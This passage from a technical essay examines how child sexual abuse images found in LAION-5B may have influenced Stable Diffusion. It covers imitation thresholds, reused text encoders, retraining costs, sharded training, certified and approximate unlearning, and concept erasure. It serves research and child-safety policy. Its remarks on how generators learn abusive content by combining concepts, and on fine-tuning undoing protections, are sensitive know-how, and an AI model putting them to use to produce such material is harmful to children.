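These numbers are very small next to the dataset. A celebrity with 364 photographs accounts for about one in 6 million images in the English subset, a smaller share than the matched abuse images had. But a few hundred images can be enough to teach a model a subject if they all show that subject and their captions use the same name for it. So it is wrong to argue that a few thousand images among billions are too few to teach a model anything.

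Those two conditions make it unlikely that Stable Diffusion learned the face of a particular victim from LAION-5B. To reach even the lower threshold for faces, at least a fifth of LAION's matches in the English subset would have had to show the same child, with captions that consistently identified the child. Other people in an image also make a face harder to learn. Verma and colleagues found 706 training images of one celebrity, Cacee Cobb, but she was alone in only 6 of them, and the model imitated her badly.

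The thresholds are estimates, however, because Verma and colleagues compared different people within one finished model instead of training new models with more or fewer photographs of the same person. This works only if the people in a set are about equally easy for the model to learn, if nothing besides the number of photographs explains the jump in resemblance, and if every photograph contributes equally. They admit that the last assumption is doubtful, since close-up portraits seem to contribute more than crowded scenes.

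Their exceptions also show that a count can miss relevant images. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 images under that name, well below the threshold, yet the model imitated her well. Another 12,177 images had captions with an earlier spelling, Thandie Newton, so the model had learned from far more images than the first count included. The same problem arises on a much larger scale with abuse images, because a model can learn most of what such an image contains from pictures that are not abuse images.

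### Two routes to abusive output

A model can learn to produce CSAM directly from abuse images. Creţu and colleagues assume that a well-trained model can generate the kinds of image it was trained on. A model can also gain this ability through compositional generalisation, by combining what it learned about children from ordinary photographs with what it learned about sex from images of adults. Because this might happen without any abuse images in the training data, Creţu and colleagues consider it insufficient to remove only those images from a dataset.

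Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data made both routes possible. A case study by the child-safety organisation Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), calls the model a "uniquely high risk" because that data contained abuse images, and also explicit images of adults alongside harmless images of minors. Thiel gave Hendrix a similar explanation and said these models are very good at combining concepts.

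The dataset had far more material that could help a model produce abusive images by combining concepts than abuse images it could learn from directly. To make the research-safe version, LAION removed about 61 million entries from the English subset, mostly because of their "not safe for work" scores. That is roughly 60,000 entries for every matched abuse image. Not all of them were explicit, but even if only a small fraction were, they would outnumber the abuse images many times over. Stable Diffusion 1.5 could therefore probably have produced abusive images even if its training data had contained no CSAM.

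If so, the abuse images could have contributed little to this ability, even though the ability is considerable. For the same reason, the imitation thresholds for faces do not apply to categories. A model can learn what a particular politician looks like only from photographs of that politician, so each one matters, but it learns the separate parts of an abusive image from millions of other pictures.

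However, an abuse image might count for much more than its share of the data suggests, because models do not combine concepts perfectly. Where they do this badly, a few direct examples could teach a model something that millions of pictures of the separate concepts did not. Stable Diffusion 1.5's developers say it struggles with requests such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. This is weak evidence, though, because placing one object on top of another is a different problem from merging two descriptions of one person.

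Thiel's report takes a position between these arguments. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, it says that the number of abuse images does not necessarily mean they drastically affected the output beyond what the model could already do by combining concepts, but that their presence "likely does still exert influence". It expresses more concern about repeated copies of the same image, because these reinforce the images of specific victims. This is a reasonable judgement, and later research on memorisation supports its emphasis on repetition, but Thiel's team counted images in the dataset and did not test what the model had learned from them.

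The question is even harder to answer for derived models. According to Partnership on AI, the models most popular among offenders in 2024 were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on explicit images of adults, and in some cases offenders had also used abuse images. When such a model produces an abusive picture, the picture alone does not show whether the ability came from LAION-5B, the later training or both.

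### Tracing an output back to training images

Research on data attribution tries to estimate how much each training image contributed to a given output. The most reliable method measures this directly, by training many models on random parts of the dataset and comparing those trained with a certain image to those trained without it. Nasr and colleagues note that earlier work did this with hundreds of small models, but they rejected the method for Stable Diffusion because training even one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars.

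A cheaper approach uses the gradients from training. If a program takes one plain gradient step on an image $x$, a measurement $m$ of the model changes by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta m \cdot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ and the gradient of the loss are the same as in the training step described earlier, and $\nabla_\theta m$ is the gradient of the measurement. The dot product multiplies the two gradients' values for each weight and adds up the results. An image gets a positive score if the changes that reduce the model's error on it also increase $m$. Adding up an image's scores from every training step that used it gives a rough estimate of its influence.

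For Stable Diffusion, the estimate would be very rough. It needs the weights from many points during training, but the developers published only a handful of checkpoints. It also ignores how an early change in the weights alters every later step. In a batch of 2,048 images, each one supplies only 1/2,048 of the average gradient, so its score is tiny and small errors can easily exceed it. Calculating scores for abuse images would also require the images themselves, which very few people can lawfully hold.

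### Has anyone measured the influence directly?

No published study appears to have compared Stable Diffusion with the same model trained without the abuse images. In the nearest experiment, Creţu and colleagues trained smaller models with and without most images of children and used a harmless stand-in for abusive output.

The full comparison would be expensive. Training Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on A100 chips, according to its model card, and a fair test would need several models of each kind to average out chance. Verma and colleagues estimated that finding the threshold for one subject by retraining could cost $10 million. Testing the models on abuse images would also mean generating illegal pictures, a problem that doesn't arise with celebrities. Researchers could use a harmless stand-in, but the result would then depend on how well it represents abuse images.

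A much simpler check would be to match the images that Stability AI or its partners downloaded against lists of known abuse images and count how many passed each filter. Anyone who still has the files could do this with the help of a child protection organisation. The result would replace the estimate of 1,300 uses with an actual count, though it would not measure the images' influence. Stability AI's published statements to Bloomberg and The Register include no such count.

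## Would retraining on cleaned data remove the influence?

Retraining an image generator from scratch would remove the influence of every abuse image that the cleaning caught, as long as no part of the new model was trained on the uncleaned data. Retraining would probably not remove the ability to generate abusive images, because a model can also gain that ability by combining what it learns from harmless pictures of children and explicit pictures of adults.

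### Why retraining is the reference standard

Retraining from scratch means training a new model, from random starting weights, on data that lacks the unwanted images. In the earlier example with a single weight, it means fitting a new weight to 2 and 4 alone. The 9 cannot affect the result because no step of the calculation uses it.

The same argument works for an image generator. If $S$ is the set of abuse images and $D'$ is a cleaned dataset that has none of them, the influence of $S$ on the new model is

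$$I_m(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[m(A(D'))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[m(A(D' \setminus S))\right] = 0$$

As before, $A$ is the training procedure and $m$ is any measurement of the finished model. $D'$ contains none of $S$, so the average of $m$ is the same whether $A$ trains on $D'$ or on $D'$ with $S$ removed. This guarantee comes from how the developer trained the model and doesn't depend on testing the model's output.

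Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard" of machine unlearning, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a paper by a large group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers. Methods that take less computation change the weights of an existing model and aim, at best, for something similar to a retrained one.

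Continuing to train an old checkpoint on cleaned data differs from retraining from scratch because the old images have already shaped its weights. A version number doesn't show which method a developer used. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers trained the base model of version 2 from scratch, but made its higher-resolution, depth and inpainting models by resuming training from that base. *Learning from Mistakes* (2023) describes the version 2.1 models as fine-tuned from 2.0. If the data for 2.0 had contained an abuse image, cleaning the data for 2.1 would not have removed that image's influence.

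### Copies that the cleaning missed

The formula covers only images that are absent from $D'$. If a dataset has eight copies of an abuse image and cleaning removes seven, the new model is still trained on the eighth. This is a realistic worry with LAION's exact fingerprints, which miss resized or re-saved copies.

Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty in copyright disputes, where a company might retrain a model without an artist's picture to show that the picture made no difference. They say it is "remarkably hard to assure" that the new training data lacks the picture, because other copies and adaptations may remain.

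Lists of known abuse images keep growing, so a developer may also have to delete a newly identified image after retraining and then retrain again. Bogen and colleagues suggest that developers could collect many requests to delete personal data and retrain periodically. Developers could do the same with newly identified abuse images, but those images would continue to influence the model in use until the next retraining.

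A developer can reduce both problems by removing much more than the listed images. Stability AI did this for version 2.0, about a year before the Stanford team published its findings. It filtered the training data using LAION's "not safe for work" detector with a threshold of 0.1, which the model card calls conservative. Most of the matches that LAION later found scored above 0.99, so the filter very probably kept nearly all the known abuse images out of the training of the part of version 2.0 that generates pictures. It must also have removed many harmless pictures.

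Only someone who kept the original files could now retrain Stable Diffusion 1.5 on exactly the same data minus the abuse images. *CommonCanvas* (2024) warns that LAION is not a stable benchmark, since the pictures behind its links change and disappear. In autumn 2024, Creţu and colleagues could download only 34.3 million of the 50 million images in LAION-Face, a collection of LAION images with human faces. A developer could still remove the abuse images' influence by retraining without them, but the new model would differ from the old one in many other ways too.

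### Parts that developers reuse

"Trained from scratch" usually refers to only one part of an image generator. Stable Diffusion has three parts: a text encoder, an autoencoder that converts pictures to latents and back, and a denoising network called a U-Net. Creţu and colleagues explain that training all three is expensive, so developers normally take the first two from earlier projects and keep their weights fixed while training the third. In its card for version 2, Stability AI describes the model as "trained from scratch" and also says it uses a "fixed, pretrained text encoder".

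A model retrained on cleaned data can still be influenced by the abuse images if it reuses a component that was trained on them, such as a text encoder. The training procedure $A$ produces the new model $A(D', \varphi)$ from the cleaned dataset $D'$ and the text encoder's weights $\varphi$, so anything the abuse images did to $\varphi$ also affects the new model.

The text encoders in Stable Diffusion have different histories:

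| Version | Text encoder | Did LAION data train it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | No |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | CLIP ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | The second one only |

OpenAI's CLIP cannot have learned from LAION-5B, because LAION used CLIP to build the dataset. But OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained abuse images.

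OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. LAION trained its H/14 version on LAION-2B, the English subset of LAION-5B, according to *Large Scale OpenCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022). Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses this model as its text encoder, which The Decoder called the release's most important new feature. *SDXL* (Podell, English et al., 2023) added a second text encoder. *oboro* (2025), a paper about another image generator, identifies that encoder as the larger OpenCLIP model. LAION also trained the larger model on LAION-2B, according to its *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*. *oboro* adds that SDXL's own training data is undisclosed but presumed to include LAION images.

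Version 2.0's developers strictly filtered the data for the denoising network, but they used a text encoder trained on the English subset before LAION cleaned it. The encoder's name ends in "laion2B-s32B-b79K", which indicates that LAION trained it on 32 billion examples, or about 14 passes through the subset. The subset contained roughly 980 links that LAION later matched with abuse lists. If LAION trained on all of them, the encoder's training used known abuse images about 13,500 times, ten times the estimate for version 1.5's denoising network.

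This probably matters much less than one might expect from the number. CLIP training teaches one network to convert captions into numbers and another to convert images, so that matching pairs get similar numbers. Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses only the caption network, called the text encoder, which cannot draw anything and could hardly pass on a victim's face. The abuse images might have slightly changed which words it treats as related. Nobody appears to have measured such an effect, but a developer who wants to claim that the images had no influence at all would need a new text encoder. LAION expects researchers to use Re-LAION-5B to train OpenCLIP models, so a suitable dataset exists.

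The autoencoder also learns from pictures. It is trained to compress and restore images of any subject, so a few thousand abuse images among many millions would probably have affected it very little. Developers sometimes replace it, as they did for SDXL.

Other models can affect a new generator without becoming part of it, for example by writing the captions it learns from. *CommonCanvas* (2023) describes an image generator whose makers used BLIP-2, a pretrained model, to caption all their training pictures. BLIP-2's own training data affected those captions.

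A filtering model has even weaker influence because it only chooses which pictures to keep. A program that recognises abuse images generally has to learn from them, so it would be a mistake to insist that filters must never have done so. Bogen and colleagues make this point about a filter for Spiderman, which has to learn what Spiderman looks like.

Synthetic pictures are a more serious problem. Some developers add computer-generated images to their training data, and *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024), a paper on low-cost training, explores this option. If the old model generated those images, the new one learns partly from the old one's weights. Ordinary synthetic landscapes would carry almost no influence from the abuse images, but retraining would no longer guarantee its complete removal. The developer would have to argue that the remaining influence is negligible.

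### Models built on the old one

Retraining produces a new base model, but it does not change the models that people already derived from the old one. A derived model's weights are $\theta_{\text{parent}} + \Delta$, where $\theta_{\text{parent}}$ is the old model's weights and $\Delta$ is the change made to them.

The maker of a derived model usually cannot keep $\Delta$ and add it to the new base. The text encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 and XL describe each piece of text with 768, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers respectively, so the connected parts of the networks have different sizes, and an add-on for one version does not fit another. Even if the new base had the same design, its training would have started from different random weights, so a change that improved the old model would be close to meaningless in the new one.

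The old $\Delta$ may also carry influence itself. Further training calculates it as a sum of steps

$$\Delta = -\eta \sum_k \nabla_\theta L(\theta_k), \qquad \theta_0 = \theta_{\text{parent}}$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the weights after $k$ steps. Every gradient in the sum depends on the weights at that moment, and those depend on the parent.

The maker of a derived model therefore has to repeat the further training on the new base, using the same pictures as before. Remaking a merged model requires clean versions of all its parent models. Many makers have probably lost their training pictures or moved on to other projects. If a maker's own pictures included abuse images, a clean base would not remove the influence of those images.

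### Removing images and suppressing outputs

Even a perfect retraining might leave a model able to generate what its developers wanted to prevent. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression, two aims that people often confuse. Removal means certain training data no longer shapes the model's weights. Suppression means certain outputs become less likely, because developers have either adjusted the model or put a filter around it. Retraining achieves removal, but it suppresses an output only if the model cannot learn to produce it from the remaining data.

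For example, a developer can delete every document that contains a particular phone number and retrain, but the new model might still generate that number because it has learned from other numbers what a phone number looks like. Conversely, a filter can stop a model from displaying a picture that its weights still encode.

Bogen and colleagues' example for images is CommonCanvas, a model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. The training data had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so they treat the model as equivalent to one retrained without them. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the data included openly licensed photographs taken at places such as Disney World.

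The example shows that removing one set of images may leave others that teach the same subject. It is weaker evidence that a model can invent the subject by combining unrelated pictures, since the training data still included photographs of Mickey Mouse. CommonCanvas also used components trained on older data. *CommonCanvas* (2024) reports that its makers fitted the larger version of the network to Stable Diffusion 2's text encoder, which LAION had trained on LAION-2B, and took the autoencoder from SDXL. The encoder could have helped the model connect the name with the character, though it could not have supplied the drawing.

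A developer who wanted to stop a model from ever generating Mickey Mouse would have to decide which related images to remove from the training data. If the developer deleted only the official drawings, photographs of him would remain, but removing every cartoon mouse would make the model worse for other uses. Bogen and colleagues think this choice is difficult and perhaps arbitrary.

Removing CSAM from the training data may be necessary, but it does not seem sufficient. A person in an abuse image has a strong reason to want no model to learn from it, whatever else the model can do. But people can also use a model to create new abusive images of other children, and removing the known images may do little to prevent that.

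### An experiment with a harmless stand-in

Child safety organisations, including Thorn, have recommended a broader kind of removal, in which developers filter out all images of children from any dataset that also has adult sexual content. The model then has only one of the two subjects it would need to combine to generate abuse images. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the recommendations.

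Creţu and colleagues tested how well this works, in a paper accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They could not legally or ethically test for abusive images, so they used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. Glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and how old they seem.

The researchers first had to find the images of children. They compared more than 20 automatic methods, including programs that estimate age from faces, models that answer questions about an image, and searches for words in captions. The best method, which combined a picture model with a long list of words, found 93.9% of the images of children in a hand-labelled sample of 10,000. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children. If 7% of the images in LAION's English subset show children, as in one of the datasets the researchers used, the method would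 miss about 10 million of them.

They then trained models with the design of Stable Diffusion 1 on two datasets, one with 2.3 million general images and the other with the 34.3 million images from LAION-Face. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another on only those that remained after filtering. The two models in each pair had the same starting weights, image order and random noise, so any difference between them came from the filtering. They estimated that about 9,800 images of children remained in the smaller dataset after filtering and 519,000 in the larger one, or 0.6% and 2% of the remaining images.

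Human raters were less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses, by more than two points on a seven-point scale. But a user needed only 12 attempts with the filtered model from the smaller dataset, and 9 with the one from the larger dataset, to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Creţu and colleagues describe this as only a few more attempts than the unfiltered models needed. By the formula given earlier, each attempt with the filtered models succeeded roughly a quarter of the time.

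The number of attempts understates how much harder filtering made it to generate young children. Raters thought the children in the unfiltered models' pictures were about 7 or 8 years old on average, but about 15 in the filtered models' pictures. Some of the successes after filtering were therefore pictures of teenagers, whom the raters could less easily tell from adults.

The experiment also tested whether filtering damages other abilities. The model trained on filtered LAION-Face data was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in a collection of faces show children. It also more often drew women and mothers in the style of a painting, and mothers looked older with both datasets. A more selective filter, which removed fewer harmless pictures, fixed some of these problems but caused others. A standard measure of general image quality showed a significant change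 in only two cases, so developers could easily overlook such effects.

All of these results are for models that users have not modified. Modifying the published weights undid most or all of the protection, even for a concept that had been completely absent from the training data.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to LAION-5B. Some of the children the filter missed must have been wearing glasses, so the models may have learned partly from direct examples and not only by combining concepts. Creţu and colleagues also acknowledge that abusive images are more complex than a face with glasses, and so may be harder to produce by combining concepts. But they expect larger models to combine concepts more easily, and they point out that a filter with the same detection rate leaves more images of children in a larger dataset.

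Removing a whole subject from the training data can work if the filter is broad enough. Creţu and colleagues cite OpenAI, which trained a version of its GLIDE image generator without pictures of people and could not get it to draw a person. However, few users would want a generator with that limitation.

### A model trained on Re-LAION-5B

LAION removed far less from Re-LAION-5B than Creţu and colleagues removed from their datasets. The research version still has about 111 million entries that LAION left out of the research-safe version, most of them because of their "not safe for work" scores.

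Neither version excludes images of children in general. If children appear in 7% of the images, as in the smaller of Creţu and colleagues' datasets, Re-LAION-5B links to nearly 400 million pictures of them. The true share could easily be higher or lower, but the number of pictures is certainly very large.

A new model trained on the research version, with new or clean components, would be free of the influence of the known abuse images. It could not have memorised those pictures or learned a victim's face from them, although it might still learn from copies that LAION's fingerprints missed. It would also learn about children and about adult sexual content from many millions of pictures, so it could well be able to combine the two. The experiment with glasses makes this more likely, since a dataset in which only 0.6% of images showed children was enough for a model to draw them.

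The research-safe version would be better because it has much less explicit material, but Stable Diffusion 2 suggests that it would still not be enough. Its developers filtered with a threshold of 0.1, far stricter than LAION's 0.45, but Creţu and colleagues cite later studies in which the version 2 models still generated sexually explicit content. A developer would have to remove nearly all the explicit images or nearly all the images of children to make combination much harder, and no existing detector can reliably find either across billions of pictures.

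### What retraining costs

The earliest published estimate of the cost of training Stable Diffusion is about $600,000. It dates from 2022, and *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) repeats it. The developers reported using 150,000 hours of A100 chip time for version 1.5, which works out to $4 an hour. Stability AI's model card for version 2 lists 200,000 hours, although under a heading left over from version 1, and *Stretching Each Dollar* gives the same number for version 2.1. At $4 an hour, 200,000 hours would cost $800,000.

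Training costs have since fallen sharply. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes a chapter on CommonCanvas, which needed about 70 million images, less than 3% of the number in LAION. The chapter reports that people rated the largest CommonCanvas model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, and that its makers sped up training by a factor of 2.71. *Stretching Each Dollar* reports a much larger reduction in cost, with a small but competitive model trained in 2.6 days on one machine with eight H100 chips, for $1,890.

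However, the $1,890 covered only the denoising network. Creţu and colleagues list this work among the projects that keep a pretrained text encoder and autoencoder fixed. LAION reports that it trained the H/14 text encoder on 824 chips, each processing 42 examples a second. At that speed, 32 billion examples take about 210,000 chip-hours, slightly more than Stable Diffusion 2 itself took. Retraining version 2 together with its encoder would have cost about $1.6 million at the 2022 price. Newer methods would probably reduce this, though a developer who used a smaller encoder to save money might get a model that follows captions less well.

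Careful filtering adds to the cost of retraining. Creţu and colleagues needed eight A100 chips for nine days to check the 34.3 million images of LAION-Face. At the same rate, checking the English subset of LAION-5B would take about 117,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $470,000 at $4 per chip-hour. Matching fingerprints against lists of known images is much cheaper, but it finds only images on those lists.

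These sums are modest for a company that sells image generators, and a university group could afford the cheapest methods. A volunteer who published a derived model for free would find the expense much harder to justify. Most of the older models would therefore probably stay as they are even if Stability AI retrained all of its own, and people with copies could keep using them.

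## Can the influence be removed without retraining?

Nobody has shown how to remove the abuse images' influence from a model like Stable Diffusion 1.5 without retraining it. Machine unlearning can remove the influence exactly only if developers designed the model for it in advance. Other methods can stop a finished model from copying a particular photograph or generating a category of image, but the model's weights may still be influenced by the photographs.

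Removal is easy if the model is simple enough. In the earlier example, training on 2, 4 and 9 set a single weight to their average, 5. Multiplying 5 by 3 gives the total, 15. Subtracting 9 and dividing by 2 then gives 3, exactly what retraining on 2 and 4 would give. This works because a formula links the data to the weight and the 9 is available to subtract. Image generators have no such formula, and a developer may not lawfully hold the abuse images.

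### Training in separate pieces

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes an exact method called SISA training. The developer splits the dataset into shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the shard's data in slices and saving the model's weights before each new slice. To delete a picture, the developer loads the weights saved just before the slice containing it was added, then retrains that model from there without the picture. The other models never used the picture, so they don't need retraining. The system combines the models' outputs by vote.

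Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method on classifiers, using 20 shards of 50 slices each. Deleting data was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, deletion was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points.

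These savings would disappear with LAION-5B. Its English subset had roughly 980 links to known abuse images, an average of 49 per shard, so the developer would have to retrain all 20 models. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only if there are fewer than about three deletions per shard. Deleting 980 images would therefore require more than 300 shards, and on complex tasks more shards make the combined model less accurate. They also suggest grouping the data most likely to need deletion. That could have worked here because most known abuse images had very high "not safe for work" scores, but a developer who knew that would have done better to leave those images out of the training data.

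The method cannot help a model trained in the ordinary way, where every picture changes the same weights. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that there is no efficient way to measure what one picture contributed, so nobody can subtract it. The developer can only go back to weights saved before the picture was used in training. By the earlier estimate, the first training stage of version 1.5 used a known abuse image about once every 1,150 steps. The last clean checkpoint would therefore probably come from the first 0.1% of the run, and continuing from it would take almost as much computation as starting again.

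Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2023), in *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models*, applied sharding to image generators. They train one model on each source of data and combine the models' noise estimates at every step of generation:

$$\epsilon(z_t, t) = \sum_i w_i(z_t, t)\, \epsilon_i(z_t, t)$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the estimate from the model trained on source $i$, and $w_i$ is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the noisy picture $z_t$ came from that source. If one model was trained on pictures of birds and another on pictures of cars, they get equal weight while the picture is mostly noise, and one gets most of the weight as the picture becomes recognisable. Deleting a source means dropping the model trained on it.

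Golatkar and colleagues measured quality with FID, a score that is lower when a large group of generated pictures is more like real ones. Splitting collections of pets, birds and cars into eight parts raised the average FID only from 5.93 to 6.54.

However, their text-to-image version starts from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trains a separate copy of it on each part of a smaller dataset. They can exactly remove the influence of any part of the smaller dataset, but every copy keeps what Stable Diffusion 2.1 learned from its original training pictures. The approach therefore needs a safe starting model, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 is not safe.

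### What approximate removal promises

Approximate methods edit the existing weights to get a model that is hard to tell from a retrained one. The usual definition, which *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) credits to Neel and colleagues, requires that for every collection $R$ of possible models

$$\Pr\left[U(A(D), D, S) \in R\right] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr\left[A(D \setminus S) \in R\right] + \delta$$

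and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped.

- $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full dataset and $S$ the unwanted images, as before. $A(D \setminus S)$ is therefore a model retrained without them.
- $U$ is the unlearning method. It starts from the trained model $A(D)$ and may use both the dataset and the unwanted images.
- $R$ could be, for example, all models that can reproduce a certain photograph.
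- $\Pr$ is the probability over everything that chance decides during training and unlearning.
- $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities may differ in proportion.
- $\delta$ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, describes as an upper bound on the probability of failure.

Suppose that 1% of retrained models could reproduce the photograph, and that $\delta$ is 0.01%. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, at most about 1.12% of unlearned models can reproduce it. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the limit is 2.73%. If $\varepsilon$ is 5, the limit is 148%, which guarantees nothing. A claim of "certified" unlearning therefore means little without the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, explains that when both are zero, unlearned and retrained models have identical distributions and removal is exact.

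Certified methods usually add random noise. *SoK* describes one that trains the model further on the remaining data while adding noise, and *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) describes another that makes a single calculated correction to the weights and then adds noise. The noise hides the remaining difference between the edited model and a retrained one, but it can damage what the model learned from harmless pictures. Golatkar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing techniques did not transfer to large diffusion models, and nobody appears to have published a certificate for Stable Diffusion since.

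A certificate would also guarantee less than many people expect. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* stresses that the definition covers only what the model learned because it was trained on the unwanted examples, and proposes calling the removal of this "untraining" to avoid confusion. A retrained model may still handle some of those examples well because it generalises from other data, and then the unlearned model should too. An image generator that met the definition perfectly could still produce abusive images by combining concepts, as a retrained one could.

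### Removing a particular image

Several recent methods try to remove chosen images from diffusion models, but they don't certify that the images' influence is gone. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) cite the abuse images in LAION as one reason for their work. They began with two simple methods, both of which fail. Naive deletion trains the model further on the images it should keep. NegGrad changes the weights to increase the model's error on the unwanted image.

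Their own method, SISS, combines the two. If $L_D$ is the average loss over all $n$ training pictures and $L_S$ is the average loss over the $k$ unwanted ones, SISS minimises

$$\frac{n}{n-k}\, L_D - (1+s)\, \frac{k}{n-k}\, L_S$$

With $s = 0$, the formula equals the average loss on the pictures to keep. A positive $s$ pushes the model further away from the unwanted ones. The researchers adjusted $s$ during training to keep this push at about a tenth of the strength of the pull towards the pictures to keep. They also saved computation by using one noisy picture for both parts of the formula.

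Researchers tested the methods on a model trained on 30,000 celebrity portraits, removing six faces in separate experiments. To check each removal, they partly covered the face with noise, had the model restore it, and scored how similar the restored image was to the original. A score near 1 means a close copy.

| Method | Similarity to the unwanted face | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 30.3 |
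| Naive deletion | 0.87 | 19.6 |
| NegGrad | 0.02 | 334.3 |
| SISS | 0.36 | 25.1 |

Naive deletion did not remove the face, and NegGrad ruined the model. SISS more than halved the similarity to the original face without harming image quality, and quality was still good after the researchers removed 50 faces one after another.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *ReTrack* why naive deletion fails. Further training on the remaining pictures corrects the model's predictions near those pictures, but rarely near the unwanted one. To correct predictions there, ReTrack adds noise to the unwanted picture and trains the model to restore it as one of the 10 most similar remaining pictures. These are already close to the unwanted one, so the model needs only a small correction. In tests on 10 faces, ReTrack reduced the similarity from 0.88 to 0.41, compared with 0.50 for SISS.

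Both teams also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4. Alberti and colleagues chose 45 captions for which the model reproduced a training image. For each caption, they generated 128 pictures, sorted them into copies and non-copies, and trained the model away from the copies. Nearly 90% of the removals succeeded, meaning that none of 16 new pictures was a copy and image quality stayed acceptable. Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on 48 pairs of images and captions. After only 30 training steps per image, ReTrack reduced similarity more than any other method that preserved quality.

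These are good results for memorised pictures. Version 1.5 was probably trained on one or two hundred distinct abuse images from the known lists, so treating each for 30 to 60 steps would take very little computation compared with the 1.5 million steps of the original training. But most of those images probably aren't memorised. The Stable Diffusion tests counted copies before and after unlearning, so they could not detect the influence of a picture that the model never copied.

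Even for memorised pictures, fewer copies in a model's output do not prove that the pictures' influence is gone. Neither team retrained the portrait model without the chosen faces, so nobody knows what similarity score a clean model would get. Alberti and colleagues did make this comparison in a small test, using a model trained on handwritten digits and, many times over, on one picture of a T-shirt. They measured how unlikely the T-shirt picture was under each model, with higher scores meaning less likely. The original model scored 1.00, the retrained one 6.17, and the one treated with SISS 8.09.

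The researchers present this as an improvement on retraining because the T-shirt is even less likely to appear. Under the formal definition, however, it is a flaw because the result differs from the retrained model. Overshooting may be harmless or even welcome to someone who wants a photograph never to reappear, but it does not restore the model that would have existed without the photograph.

### Unlearning images that nobody may hold

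SISS, ReTrack and NegGrad all calculate the model's error on the unwanted picture, so whoever runs them must have that picture. Some methods reduce the need for other data, and *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (2025) describes one that uses only the data to be removed. This helps a company that has lost its training set, but not when the unwanted images are illegal. Naive deletion doesn't need the unwanted images, but it left the faces intact.

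Alberti and colleagues note a similar problem with copyrighted pictures, where their method may not be legally sufficient because it reuses them. Their Stable Diffusion experiments avoided the original files by using copies the model generated, but doing the same for abuse images would mean deliberately generating illegal images. It would also work only for images the model had memorised.

A hash cannot replace the picture, because nobody can compute the model's error on a picture from its hash. Developers can use hashes to find which stored files to delete before retraining, or which shard to retrain if they used shards. Keeping the compressed latents instead of the pictures would still amount to keeping the pictures, because a decoder can turn the latents back into them.

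Harmless stand-ins are more promising, but they only approximate the deleted images. In the single-weight example, someone without the 9 might subtract an 8 instead and get 3.5, which is closer to the right answer of 3 than the original 5 was. With an image generator, nobody could tell how close a stand-in was to the real picture, and the stand-in could not contain the victim's face. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* does offer a guarantee using a substitute dataset, but that dataset stands in for the original training data in general. Harmless training pictures are easier to replace than the contribution of one particular photograph.

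The most practical solution would be for an organisation that can lawfully handle the images to do the unlearning. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection already checked matches for the Stanford team. A developer could send such an organisation the model and the software, and it could run the process on its own computers and return only the edited weights. The process would need little computing power, but the organisation would need the pictures as well as their hashes, and staff who could run the software. Nobody appears to have published an attempt. The approach would be worth trying for any abuse images that a model has memorised, because those could harm the victims most directly.

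### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure avoids the problem because it needs only a description of what the model should stop drawing. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Many, Forget Right*, give the general form of the training objective. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{target}}) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t, t, c_{\text{neutral}})\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{keep}}) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t, t, c_{\text{keep}})\|^2 + \lambda_2 \|\theta - \theta_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

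Suppose a developer wants to erase horses:

1. The developer makes two copies of the model and freezes one, whose noise estimates are $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$.
2. The training program gives the frozen copy a noisy picture with a neutral caption, such as "an animal" or an empty one, and records its noise estimate.
3. It gives the other copy the same noisy picture with the caption "a horse", and changes the weights to bring that estimate closer to the recorded one. This is the first part of the formula.
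4. It also compares the two copies on captions about other subjects, such as "a car", and penalises any difference.
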